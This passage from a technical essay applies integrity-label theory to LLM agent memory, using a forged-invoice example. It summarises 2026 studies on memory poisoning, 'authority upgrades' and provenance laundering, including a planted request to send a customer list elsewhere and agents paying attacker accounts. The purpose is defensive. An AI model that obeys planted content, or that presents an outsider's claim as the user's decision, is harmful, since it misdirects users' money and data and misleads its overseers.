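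| Payment plan | updated profile (0), user's request (2), operator's payment rules (3) | min(0, 2, 3) = 0, external |

Most of the payment plan may come from the user and the operator, but it has the same label as the invoice, its least-trusted input. Summarising or copying the plan won't raise its label, because the label of derived data is the minimum of its inputs' labels. Only an entitled party can raise it, through a deliberate act called endorsement. The inputs keep their own labels, so the agent could go back to the original supplier profile and write a new plan with a tool-level label.

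### Why the lowest label and not the average

A summary of nineteen trusted messages and one untrusted invoice should be trusted no more than the invoice. Denning's argument for this rule is that if a system lets a program store a + b where a alone is not allowed, the program can store a there whenever b is zero. Similarly, a summary may keep the account number from the invoice and leave out everything else. The nineteen trusted messages don't make that number more trustworthy if none of them mentions an account.

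Denning also argued that the combined label should be no stricter than necessary. If a and b may each go to the same place, a program can move them there one at a time and combine them on arrival, so forbidding the combination would be pointless. The lowest trust level among the inputs is therefore the highest safe label for the result.

Biba proved that the protection holds over any number of steps. Suppose information passes from file o₁ through a series of programs and files to file oₙ₊₁. Under the low-water mark for subjects, each program drops at least as low as the file it reads, and it can then write only to files at or below its new level. No step can raise the level, so

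label(oₙ₊₁) ≤ label(o₁).

The proof doesn't depend on what the programs do to the data. This makes the rule attractive for an agent's notes, because the label on account X stays external no matter how often the agent rewrites the notes.

A label shows only that an input could have influenced the result. The note that a supplier's invoices usually arrive in the last week of the month would be labeled external too, although it is harmless. Biba noted that analyzing in detail what a program did with its inputs could give a more precise label. But that is difficult with a language model, since any part of its context may affect any part of what it writes. A high label also doesn't make data correct, since a user's mistake still has the user's label.

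### Influence that leaves no note

The rule can also fail to track some kinds of influence. Denning discusses a short program, by the computer scientist J. S. Fenton, that makes one variable an exact copy of another but leaves the copy with the wrong label. This happens because the system updates a variable's label only when the program writes to it, and the attacker's value has its effect by preventing a write. Denning shows that the problem remains when the program is split between two processes, because the system discards the first process's label before the second one starts.

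An agent that works in separate sessions could have the same problem. Suppose the user tells the agent to put a hold on any supplier whose invoice looks suspicious, and later to pay every supplier that has no hold. In the first session, a forged invoice looks fine, so the agent writes nothing. In the second session, the agent starts with a clean context, finds no hold and pays. The invoice determined the outcome, but no external note exists to lower the payment's label.

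Denning's remedy was to analyse the program before it ran, find every variable that a branch might change, and lower that variable's label whether or not the change happened. This works for a fixed program because all the branches are in its code. A harness has no complete list of the notes an agent might have written, but it could still protect a few important records this way. For example, it could lower the label on a supplier's hold status whenever the agent reads that supplier's invoice.

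### LOMAC

*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) aimed to make the low-water-mark policy acceptable to ordinary Linux users. It has only two levels, high for the operating system's programs and settings, and low for users' files, downloads and network connections. Files keep their levels, but a program that reads anything low drops to low and never rises again. Low programs can't change high files. A web server therefore drops to low when it receives its first message from the network, and an attacker who takes it over can't alter the operating system, even with root privileges.

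Some programs have to break this rule to do their jobs. The program that sets up a computer's network connection needs to change system settings on instructions from a remote server. The system log has to accept messages from low programs, and administrators need to log in over the network. LOMAC therefore has a short list of trusted programs that it never demotes. It also has a tool for copying downloaded software updates into the high part of the system, presumably after an administrator has checked them. If an attacker takes over a trusted program while it is running at the high level, LOMAC won't stop the attacker from damaging the system.

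Fraser had only an anecdote, not a formal study, about how well people coped with LOMAC. He reinstalled it on the workstation of his laboratory's chief scientist and forgot to tell anyone. Nobody noticed for 11 days, though the chief scientist used the machine only lightly during that time.

LOMAC could be this unobtrusive partly because it did not try to protect users' files from each other. Everything an ordinary user did was already at the low level, so reading a download could not lower it further. An earlier version had a useful three-level configuration that protected some user files, but people had to run separate text editors for files at different levels. Fraser left this feature out of the 2001 version, but an agent needs that kind of protection, because LOMAC would put both the user's instructions and the stranger's invoice at the low level.

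### Self-revocation

A program that drops a level can lose access to its own work. Suppose an agent opens the user's list of verified suppliers to correct a phone number, then reads an invoice before saving the change. Reading the invoice drops the agent to the external level, so it can no longer save, even though the invoice had nothing to do with the phone number. Stony Brook University Secure Systems Lab's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* calls this self-revocation and says it causes unexpected application failures. Biba had already warned that a program could sabotage its own work in this way, and that the only way to recover was to restart it.

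The Stony Brook system stops a program from opening the lower-level file if doing so would later prevent the program from saving its work. This is easier to handle than a failed save, because the agent can still save the phone number first and then read the invoice, or read the invoice in a separate session. But if the agent needed information from the invoice to decide what to write in the list, the rule would still block that change, only earlier.

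Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014) also discuss self-revocation in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*. They write that mainstream operating systems have not adopted most advances in information flow control, because strict controls can make a system less useful.

### Windows integrity levels

Windows has used integrity levels since Vista, but applies the least-trusted-input rule only in part. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control* lists four levels: low, medium, high and system. A standard user's programs normally run at medium, and by default a program cannot write to anything above its own level. When a user starts a program, Windows gives it the lower of the user's level and the program file's level.

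Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control in Windows Vista* describes an email attachment that Windows saves at the low integrity level because it came from the internet. If the user runs the attachment, it can read the user's documents but not change them.

However, a program that reads low-level data keeps its level. The restrictions in Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* all apply to lower-level programs that try to act on higher-level objects. A medium-level text editor can therefore open a low-level file and save a copy at medium. Microsoft describes its mechanism as a form of Biba's model, and in this respect it works like the ring policy.

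Compatibility was another reason for compromise. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* explains that an administrator's medium-level and high-level programs share user settings because existing applications need this. A medium-level program can therefore change settings that a high-level program later reads. A setuid program that loads an altered settings file has a similar problem.

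Windows treats running a file as more dangerous than reading one. This is reasonable for a text editor, which can display an instruction without carrying it out. Biba treated running a file as a form of reading, because a program gets its instructions by reading them. His view suits language models better, since an agent may act on an instruction simply because it has read it. An agent running at medium integrity could read a low-integrity attachment and save a medium-integrity note about it without breaking any Windows rules.

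### How labels drift downward

Even if no program fails, labels tend to drop over time. Biba expected that, under the low-water mark for objects, careless programs would eventually bring every program and file down to the lowest level in use. Kolluri and colleagues likewise warn that the label on an agent's context can quickly become too restrictive.

Suppose an agent consolidates its history in batches, and 5% of the items it reads are untrusted and appear at random. The chance that a batch of n items contains no untrusted ones is 0.95ⁿ, which falls quickly as n grows.

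| Items in the batch | Chance that all are trusted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

Consolidating in stages makes no difference, because if the agent writes five notes from 20 items each and later merges them, the final note still depends on all 100 items. The 5% figure is only an illustration. Real untrusted items probably come in clusters, such as during a morning spent reading email, which would leave more batches free of them.

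The agent could slow the drift by basing each note on fewer items. If it wrote a separate note for each of 50 items, on average 47 or 48 would keep a trusted label, whereas a single note about all 50 would probably lose it. The agent could also consolidate trusted and untrusted items separately, but some useful notes depend on both, such as one that compares an invoice with the user's own record of what they ordered.

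Denning describes systems in which a storage location keeps its more restrictive label even after a program has replaced everything in it, and another system in which the label can become less restrictive again. The second approach makes more sense for an agent's notes. If the agent deletes an external note and writes a new one entirely from the user's messages, the old invoice should no longer restrict the note's label. This is safe only if the harness can confirm that the agent had nothing external in its context when it wrote the new note.

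The agent can still use an external note to answer questions or find documents. But if nearly every note is external, the label no longer helps the harness distinguish the supplier's real account from the fraudster's, so the harness has to block payments to both or allow both. Developers would then be tempted to add exceptions, as Fraser did with his list of trusted programs.

### Clark and Wilson's alternative

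Businesses couldn't operate if information from outside stayed untrusted forever. A bank, for example, has to turn a customer's deposit slip into a ledger entry. David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, proposed a way to do this in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Professional societies and US government bodies sponsored a workshop in response that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

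Clark and Wilson called data that needs protection, such as a ledger, "constrained" and data from outside, such as what a customer types into a form, "unconstrained". Only certified programs, called transformation procedures, may change constrained data. Other procedures check that the constrained data is valid, for instance that the accounts balance. The system also keeps a list of who may run each transformation procedure on which data, and the person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

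A transformation procedure may accept unconstrained data only if its certifier has established that, for every possible input, the procedure either produces valid constrained data or rejects the input. In the invoice case, a procedure could check that the supplier exists, that the account number has the right format and that a second employee has confirmed the number by phone. The number could then enter the supplier file with the same standing as everything else there. Under the least-trusted-input rule alone, it would remain external even after the phone call.

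LOMAC's trusted programs are a rough version of the same idea, because they can also carry low-level data into high-level files. Clark and Wilson's approach has stricter requirements for trusting a program, but a mistake in certification would let bad data in with full authority.

### Could anyone certify a language model?

To certify a language model as a transformation procedure, someone would have to show that it writes a valid note, or none at all, whatever text it reads. This is hard even for ordinary software, but there a certifier can read the code and compare it with a specification. Nobody can yet do that for a large language model. Tests can show that a model usually handles forged invoices well, but they cover only a small share of possible inputs, and an attacker can search the rest. The certifier would also have to start again whenever the developer changed the model.

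Even a perfectly accurate model would not solve the problem, because "The supplier asks for payment to account X" is a correct summary of the forged invoice. Fei and colleagues proved that the text alone cannot expose a convincing forgery, so the procedure would still need outside evidence.

It seems more realistic to certify the ordinary code around the model. The model could read the invoice and propose a new account number, and a short program could reject the change unless a second employee had confirmed it. The certifier would need to examine only that program and the confirmation process. The confirmed number would go into the supplier file, while the model's own note about the invoice would stay external. This works for account numbers because a program can compare them exactly. Advice about how to deal with the supplier would be much harder to check, because nobody has a precise definition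 of valid advice.

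## What happens to a source's authority when a model writes the note?

Under the least-trusted-input rule, the note about account X stays at the external level if the harness has recorded that it came from an invoice. The note's text may no longer show that source. A model can rewrite "the sender asks for payment to account X" as "the supplier's account is X", which keeps the account number but drops the sender. The note then implies more authority than the invoice had, which is called an authority upgrade.

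### Why operating systems offer no close match

When a program copies a file, it can also copy metadata such as the owner and date. Some programs don't, but the copy still matches the original byte for byte, so an administrator can find the original by comparing files. This doesn't work for an agent's paraphrase of an invoice, because the paraphrase is new text with the agent as its author and need not contain any trace of the invoice.

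A compiler is a closer comparison, since its output looks nothing like its input. But a compiler is fixed code, so anyone who doubts where a program came from can compile the source again and compare the results. A model may word a note differently each time, and it can merge a user's remark with a line from the invoice in one sentence.

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) describes an agent that reads a web page while researching a task. The page contains a request to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves the request as a note in its own words, and weeks later the user asks about backups. A defence that inspects the note's wording finds nothing unusual, and one that traces its sources gets only as far back as the agent.

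Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, define an authority upgrade formally. Let ℓ be the label that a claim's source deserves, and Π(ℓ) the set of uses that this label permits. Let Π̂(m) be the set of uses that the wording of note m implies. The note upgrades the claim when

Π̂(m) ⊈ Π(ℓ),

so that the wording implies at least one use the source doesn't permit. The claim may be true, and there need not be an attacker. A model that records its own suggestion as the user's decision has upgraded it.

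### The same claim from two sources

Zhan and colleagues built a benchmark called AuthMem-Bench to measure upgrades, using 50 simulated customer service conversations with airlines, shops and phone companies. They inserted a short exchange into each conversation, in two versions. In one example, the user asks about a cancellation policy and the assistant looks it up. In the first version, the user also mentions that their home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the second, the user mentions no city, but the lookup result includes a third-party report that the user's home city is Asterhaven. Everything else is identical. If a model writes "The user's home city is Asterhaven" in both cases, its notes don't show whether the user or a third party supplied the city.

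The researchers paired each conversation with seven kinds of claim, making 350 pairs. Seven models then wrote notes under seven sets of instructions. Five sets came from memory products (two versions of Mem0, plus LangMem, Graphiti and Letta), one was loosely modelled on Mem0, and one was a minimal set for comparison. The researchers adapted the instructions to a common format instead of running the products, so the results don't show how often the products themselves go wrong.

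Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged whether the notes omitted the claim, kept it with its limits intact or upgraded it. A second model rechecked 8,686 of these verdicts, and a third settled the disagreements. A majority vote among the three would have changed 253 of the study's 44,100 verdicts.

The models upgraded claims in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions. On average, they upgraded 17.8% of the claims that the user had not made, kept 8.2% with their limits and omitted 74.0%. The rates varied widely by kind of claim.

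| Where the claim came from | What an upgraded note presents it as | Claims kept | Claims upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party report about the user | fact about the user | 55% | 39% |
| Outside procedure | standing rule | 40% | 34% |
| Suggestion by the assistant | user's decision | 27% | 13% |
| Unendorsed working detail | established fact | 21% | 17% |
| Partly the user, partly a tool | unqualified fact or rule | 19% | 16% |
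| Outside suggestion | user's preference | 16% | 3% |
| Option found by a tool | user's intention | 3% | 2% |

Account X probably belongs with the unendorsed working details. The models usually left those out, but when they kept one, they upgraded its authority more than three-quarters of the time.

### How forgetting hides the problem

GPT-5.5 with the older Mem0 instructions was the only combination with no upgrades, because its notes contained none of the 350 claims. Those instructions tell the model to use only user and assistant messages, which rules out most of the claims. Qwen3.7-Max still upgraded 75 claims under the same instructions.

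GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest upgrade rates overall, at 5.2% and 6.0%. But they kept only 11% and 13% of the claims that the user had not made, and upgraded nearly half of the ones they kept. They also left out much of what the user did say, with GPT-5.4 mini recording only 37% of the user's direct claims.

To separate remembering from attribution, Zhan and colleagues marked the claim in the conversation and told the model to store it. With the minimal instructions, the models then kept 83.5% of non-user claims, up from 25.3%, and the upgrade rate rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. The researchers then added an instruction to preserve who had made each claim, how certain it was and whether the user had endorsed it. The upgrade rate fell to 9.9%, while the models still kept 82.5% of non-user claims and 98.6% of the user's own.

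| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to store the claim | Told to store it and keep its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.2% | 44.9% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.0% | 54.6% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.4% | 59.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.2% | 59.1% | 6.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 20.7% | 55.1% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.5% | 61.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 56.3% | 0.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro went from the worst upgrade rate to the best once it was told to give the source, while GPT-5.4 mini went from second best to worst. A model's upgrade rate under ordinary instructions is therefore a poor guide to how well it can attribute claims.

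Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main vulnerability lies in the model, but their data suggest that instructions matter a great deal. LangMem's instructions tell the model to qualify anything uncertain or reported, and models using them upgraded 47% of the non-user claims they kept. The instructions loosely modelled on Mem0 tell the model not to add information about sources, and models using those upgraded 96%.

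Nobody marks the important sentence for a real agent, so 55.8% is not an estimate for ordinary use. It does indicate what could happen if an attacker made a claim look worth remembering. Piet and colleagues showed that an automated search can tune an email to do roughly that. Dropping the account from the summary doesn't guarantee safety either, because a policy can still permit the attacker's action. Fei and colleagues ran 80 such sessions, and in 26 of them the agent reread the hostile content, found the missing detail and did what the attacker wanted.

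### What the agent does with the note

Zhan and colleagues next gave each of the seven models a ready-made note and a request that left out one detail, such as the home city, so the agent had to take it from the note or ask. The action counted only if the tool call matched the expected one exactly.

| What the agent received | Acted on a claim the user never made | Acted on the user's own claim |
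|---|---|---|
| Note without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The same note, with a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Note with its source in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Note without its source, plus a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Note with its source in the text, plus a correct authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The figures in the first row nearly match because the agent received identical words in both cases, so even a perfect model could not have distinguished the two cases. The 50.3% measures how readily these models act on any remembered detail. The warning made them more cautious about everything, including what the user had actually said.

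When the text stated the source, a careful model could have refused every claim that the user never made, but the models still acted on 40.5% of them. This wording helped most when an outside suggestion was presented as the user's preference, reducing the rate from 48% to 19%. For outside procedures, the rate fell only from 59% to 54%.

Labels worked much better, though the comparison slightly favours them because only the labelled prompts explained what each label permitted. Even with the labels and explanation, GPT-5.4 mini did poorly, acting on 33% of the unauthorised claims when the note omitted their source and only the label showed they were unauthorised.

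In the last test, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the notes and later acted on them. In between, Qwen3.7-Max picked the message in the original conversation that each note came from, and ordinary code turned that message's role into a label. Without labels, the agent took the unauthorised action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%). With predicted labels, it never did, and task success barely changed (39.7% without labels and 40.0% with them). On the 70 pairs set aside for a final check, unauthorised actions fell from 10 to none, and task success stayed at 20.

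Qwen3.7-Max gave 26 of the 4,453 notes too high a label, but none of these errors led to an unauthorised action. The pairs come from only 50 conversations, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%. Nobody in the test tried to deceive the model that predicted the labels. That model also needed the original conversation, so a harness would have to label each note before discarding the conversation.

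### Notes written from hostile text

AuthMem-Bench mostly tests innocent mistakes. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers deliberate attacks, called laundering, that exploit the rewriting step. The attacker controls something the agent reads during one task, such as a web page, and wants the resulting note to justify an action in a later task. Xu and colleagues counted a note as laundered if it presented the outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or a kind of confirmation. They asked six models to write helpful notes but not to keep track of sources.

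| Model that wrote the notes | Laundered, invented cases | Attack success, invented cases | Laundered, AgentDojo cases | Attack success, AgentDojo cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87% | 27% | 96% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87% | 87% | 99% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 57% | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 93% | 100% | 49% |
| Llama3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 80% | 97% | 5% |

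There were 30 attacks in the invented set and 96 in the set based on AgentDojo. In the AgentDojo set, Qwen2.5-3B laundered almost every claim, but few of the attacks succeeded. Xu and colleagues argue that the low success rate doesn't make the memory safe. The upgraded note is still in storage, and a later task may give the agent more reason to act on it.

These laundering rates are far above the 17.8% in AuthMem-Bench. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, the text is hostile, and the models were told to write a note each time, which probably made forgetting less likely. Zhan and colleagues found a rate of 55.8% when they told models to store the claim, which is a fairer comparison.

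### Why text filters fail after a paraphrase

Xu and colleagues also tried filtering the finished notes. One filter blocked phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. A broader filter blocked web addresses and words associated with payments, passwords, deletions and other risky actions. Each cell below gives attack success, then task success.

| Test | No filter | Injection phrases | Risky words |
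|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases, notes by Qwen2.5-14B | 93%; 100% | 93%; 100% | 20%; 50% |
| Cases with less obvious wording, notes by Qwen2.5-14B | 93%; 100% | 93%; 100% | 93%; 100% |
| Simulated websites, notes by Mistral-7B | 90%; 100% | 90%; 100% | 5%; 20% |

The first filter stopped nothing because the model had already removed the telltale phrases when it tidied the text. The second filter checks what a note is about, and legitimate notes cover the same topics. It would probably block "pay this supplier at account X", but it would also block the same note with the supplier's real account.

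Inferring the source from the finished text worked no better. A strict version of this check refused every legitimate action in a test based on 726 recorded AgentDojo runs, while a permissive version let 98% of attacks through. Xu and colleagues also had models write the source into the note, with no further check on actions. On the invented cases, 97% of attacks still succeeded when Qwen2.5-3B wrote the notes, and all of them succeeded when Llama3-8B did.

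### Can the finished text reveal its authority?

A better filter would catch more attacks, but Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any system that reads only text. They call a system text-only if nothing besides the text indicates who wrote which part. Let t be everything that such a system reads, including one record that gives an account number. Text t follows the distribution P_L if a legitimate source wrote the record and P_A if an attacker did. For a system π, let p_L(π) and p_A(π) be the chances that it permits a payment to the account in the record in each case. Then

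p_L(π) − p_A(π) ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

The bound holds because the system's decision depends only on t, so each possible text has a fixed chance g(t) of approval, whoever wrote it. The two approval rates can then differ only because some texts are more common under one distribution than under the other, and that difference is at most TV. A text-only system reaches this limit if it approves exactly those texts that a legitimate source is more likely to produce than an attacker. Building it would require knowing both distributions, and the attacker chooses one of them.

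If the distance is 0.3, an agent that accepts 95% of genuine changes of bank account must also accept at least 65% of forged ones. If the attacker copies the format and typical values of genuine invoices perfectly, and nothing else in the text depends on who wrote them, the distance is 0 and the agent accepts 95% of the forgeries. A stronger model or a better prompt can't change this. The notes without sources in AuthMem-Bench are such a case, which is why the models acted on both versions equally often.

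The limit is much less restrictive for instructions. There is no reason for a genuine invoice to contain orders to an AI agent, so an injected order reveals the forgery. Fei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 write summaries in sessions where the user first asked what was in a document and later asked the agent to act on it. The policy written from the summary included the attacker's account or address in 9 of 79 cases when the document contained an injected instruction, and in 55 of 80 when it stated the same details as plain data.

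Louck tested a detector against attacks that hid an untrusted origin in three ways: the agent summarises the content itself, a trusted tool repeats it, or the attacker plants several items that seem to confirm one another. A language model scored each stored item from 0 to 100 for how malicious it seemed, and the harness blocked items that scored above a threshold. The test used three models, with 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

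| Threshold for blocking | Successful attacks, out of 81 | Legitimate actions allowed, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 23 |
| 50 | 18 | 24 |
| 75 | 21 | all |
| 100 | 45 | all |

No threshold stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action. Louck concludes that laundered and legitimate notes both look harmless, so no threshold can separate them. That is a little too strong, because a threshold of 75 cut attack success by more than half without blocking any legitimate action. The detector would be useful as one of several safeguards against paying a stranger's invoice with the user's money, but not as the only one.

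The choice of model matters too. In a separate test of planted notes that did not focus on laundering, GPT-5 flagged nothing when it served as the detector, while Claude Opus 4.1 stopped every attack with no loss of task success.

### Would better models keep the source?

One could reply that attribution is a skill that models are getting better at. The best evidence is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which upgraded only 2 of 350 claims when told to keep the source. GPT-5.5 upgraded 8, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini upgraded 104. Most of the models in AuthMem-Bench came out between February and June 2026, so newer ones may well do better. Xu and colleagues' results are little evidence either way, because their models are much older and smaller.

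Better models will probably make upgrades rarer, especially the innocent ones. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the highest upgrade rate under ordinary instructions, and its skill helped only when a developer had asked for it.

AuthMem-Bench also tests only one rewrite, whereas an agent may consolidate its notes many times. If a model loses the source in 0.6% of rewrites and the errors are independent, only about 55% of notes would retain their source after 100 rewrites. Later rewrites cannot restore a lost source, because the note no longer contains it. Real errors may not be independent, but a low error rate per rewrite is less reassuring for an agent that runs for months.

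Keeping the source in the text also helps only if the model that later reads the note takes the source into account. GPT-5.5 was among the best at keeping sources, but when it acted on the notes, it still used 41% of the claims that the text attributed to someone other than the user.

A note such as "an invoice gives the supplier's account as X" makes clear that the user never supplied the number, which is a good reason to hold the payment until somebody confirms it, though even perfect attribution would not expose a forged invoice. A harness can enforce that hold reliably only if it records the source outside the note's text, where rewriting the note cannot remove it.

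## Can the least-trusted-input rule be applied to what a model writes?

A harness that records a note's source outside the text must first determine which sources the note came from. For most programs, the code shows which inputs affected an output. But a language model computes each token from all the text in its context, so any word in a note may depend on any message in that context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls labelling model output an open problem and concludes that, for now, a system can only assume that the output carries the labels of everything in the input. Under the least-trusted-input rule, a single email from a stranger would then give the external label to every note the agent writes while that email is in its context. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is safe but may be stricter than necessary.

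### Copying and influence

Suppose the user has given the agent a supplier's phone number, as well as account B, which belongs to a second approved supplier. The agent then reads the forged invoice, which gives account X, and another outside email, which says that the second supplier now collects payments for the first. The agent writes three notes:

1. The supplier's phone number, as the user gave it.
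2. "The supplier's account is X."
3. "Pay the supplier's invoices to account B."

The first note copies a value from the user, and the second copies one from the invoice. The third is harder to label. Its account number comes from the user, but the agent would not have written the note without the email. A harness can often trace a copied value by comparing it with earlier messages, but it can't trace the email's influence this way because the note copies nothing from the email. Rajani and colleagues' attacker also supplied no value to trace, because the deputy's own code contained 41 and 42 and the attacker only chose between them.

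*SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, tracks influence by checking a written plan step by step. If the plan has a branch that depends on an outside email, every step inside the branch inherits the email's label, even if all its values come from the user. This would catch the payment to account B, but only if the decision appears in the plan as an explicit branch. When a model reads an email and writes a note, the harness has no branch to label.

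Without such a plan, the harness can label a note based on everything in the context, the sources that support each claim, or an estimate of how much each source influenced the note. In the example, these methods would give roughly the following labels.

| Note | Everything in the context | Sources of each claim | Estimated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number from the user | external | user | user, if the outside messages score low |
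| Account X from the invoice | external | external | external, if the invoice scores high |
| Payments to account B | external | user, if only the user's message mentions account B | external, if the email scores high |

### Labelling by the whole context

ClawMMU, the protection layer that Hu and colleagues propose, takes the strictest approach. They named it after the memory management unit, the hardware that checks a program's permissions whenever the program accesses memory. ClawMMU attaches a record to each piece of an agent's memory, listing its owner, where the agent may use it, which items it came from and how much authority it has. Tool results and web searches get the lowest authority level, called Evidence, and the user's messages get the highest, called Policy.

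ClawMMU follows the least-trusted-input rule and always counts the model as an input at the lowest trust level, in case an attacker's text has shaped its output. Everything the model writes is therefore Evidence, and the harness doesn't need to calculate a minimum. Even the note with the phone number starts as Evidence, although its only real source is the user, and it stays at that level unless the owner raises it.

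ClawMMU checks these records at four points. In the invoice case, they would work like this:

1. Map: when the agent fetches the invoice, the harness labels it Evidence because it came from a tool. The model can read the invoice, but nothing in its text can change the label.
2. Derive: when the agent saves its note about account X, the harness attaches the Evidence label to the stored copy.
3. Reload: when the harness retrieves the note weeks later, it checks whether the owner has revoked any of the note's sources in the meantime.
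4. Authorize: when the agent proposes a payment to account X, the harness traces the account number to the invoice and refuses to pay unless the owner approves.

The last check covers the values in a tool call, not the model's decision to make the call. Hu and colleagues don't try to control that decision, because doing so would require the harness to interpret the model's reasoning. Each tool has a reviewed list that marks every argument as checked, safe to take from anywhere, or uncovered. For a payment, the account number would be checked, while the reference line might be safe. The harness rejects any call with an uncovered argument and gives the lowest authority to any value it can't trace.

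An agent working only from its own notes therefore couldn't pay anyone without approval. If it also retrieves the user's original message, it can take account B from that message, which carries the user's authority. That is a strong reason for a harness that labels notes this coarsely to store the user's own words alongside them.

The third check deals with notes whose source turns out to be bad. Suppose the user discovers that the invoice was forged. By then, account X may be in several summaries, a search index and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent's state), and the harness may not be able to find every copy. ClawMMU gives each item a revocation counter that starts at zero and rises by one whenever the owner revokes or corrects the item. A derived note stores the current counters of all its sources, direct and indirect.

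The note about account X recorded the invoice's counter as 0. When the user revokes the invoice, its counter becomes 1, so the harness detects a mismatch the next time it loads the note. It discards the stored label and treats the note as newly arrived content. The harness keeps the current counters outside the checkpoints, so restoring the agent to an earlier state can't make the note valid again. Notes that don't depend on the invoice are unaffected.

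Hu and colleagues have not built ClawMMU yet. They plan to measure how many attacks it stops, how long its checks take and how often the owner has to approve an action. Whether people can use a design in which every note starts at the lowest level could easily depend on the number of approvals.

*Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, is also coarse. It combines the labels of everything that may have influenced a command's output and keeps one label per file between sessions. If an agent keeps all its notes in one file, adding a line from a stranger's invoice lowers the label of the whole file.

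### The cost of one label for everything

Zhan and colleagues included whole-context labelling, which gives each note the least permissive label implied by any source in the conversation, in AuthMem-Bench, their benchmark of paired conversations. Every conversation contained a tool result, which has the least permissive label in their scheme, so both versions of every note received that label.

Without labels, the agents acted on about half of the claims, whether or not the user had made them. Whole-context labels reduced this to 5.1% for both kinds of claim. Correct labels on individual claims stopped nearly as many unauthorised actions without reducing legitimate ones. Almost all of the actions that remained under whole-context labels came from GPT-5.4 mini, which acted on about 35% of each kind of claim despite the label. No other model acted on more than 0.6% of either kind.

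In the end-to-end test, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the notes and later acted on them. Whole-context labels reduced both rates to zero, the same result as an agent with no memory, while predicted labels for each note kept task success at 40%.

The benchmark is a hard test for coarse labels because every task depends on a remembered detail, and an agent that stops to ask the user fails the task. Many real tasks don't need memory to authorise anything. When a task does, and every note has the same label, the label doesn't help the harness distinguish the user's claims from a stranger's.

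### Labelling each claim

Xu and colleagues apply the minimum to each claim in a note instead of to the note as a whole. Let m be a note that a model wrote from several sources, and q a claim in it that could supply a value for a tool call. Let supp(q) be the set of sources oᵢ that support the claim. Then

auth(q, m) ≤ min { auth(oᵢ) : oᵢ ∈ supp(q) },

unless the system has recorded an approval for that particular use. If one note contains both the phone number and account X, the phone number can keep the user's authority because its only support is the user's message. Account X gets the authority of the invoice.

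Taking the minimum makes sense when a claim depends on all of its sources, as a total depends on every item in the sum. It fits less well when two sources independently state the same account number. A literal reading of the formula would lower the authority of the supplier's real account number if a stranger's email repeated it.

The harness must also find the sources that support a tool call. When the agent proposes a call, Xu and colleagues' system first looks for an explicit pointer from the call to a stored memory. If there is none, it compares the account number, web address or file name in the call with those recorded for each memory. If several memories match, it uses the least trusted. Ordinary code does this without calling a model, so an attacker gains nothing by getting the words "user-confirmed" into a note.

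The system then compares the claim's authority with the risk of the action. An external claim is enough for reading, but opening a link requires a claim from the user's history. Payments, password changes and other actions with outside effects require a claim that the user has confirmed.

No attacks succeeded in the main tests, and every legitimate action went ahead. But those actions all came with a recorded confirmation, so the tests don't show how often users would have to give one. When the researchers removed the provenance records and kept only the risk check, that check still stopped every attack, but no legitimate action succeeded.

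Missing records did much less harm than false ones. With 20% of the provenance records missing, no attacks succeeded and 81% of legitimate actions still worked. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks got through. When they marked 10% of risky actions as less risky than they were, 11.2% of attacks got through.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) compared the two approaches in a scripted test with 13 legitimate actions, such as payments and emails, for which the agent's context contained both trusted and untrusted material. A harness that labelled the whole context blocked all 13. One that checked each argument's source completed 9, in some cases by replacing an attacker's value with a trusted one from a bill, and it blocked every value the attacker had supplied.

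Per-claim labels work well when a model copies a claim from an input, but they can fail to record that another input influenced what it wrote. For example, the note "Pay the supplier's invoices to account B" could keep the user's authority even though a stranger's email prompted it, because only the user's message mentions account B.

### Estimating influence

Ouyang and Hou's own system, MemLineage, tries to measure influence. When the model writes a new memory, the harness links it to each item in the context and gives each link a weight from 0 to 1. The weight can come from a second model that judges how much the item influenced the new memory. Only links with a weight above a threshold τ count. If w(p, c) is the weight of the link from item p to new memory c, then

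trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }.

The numbers run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, so taking the maximum selects the least-trusted source. This is the least-trusted-input rule, except that weak links are ignored.

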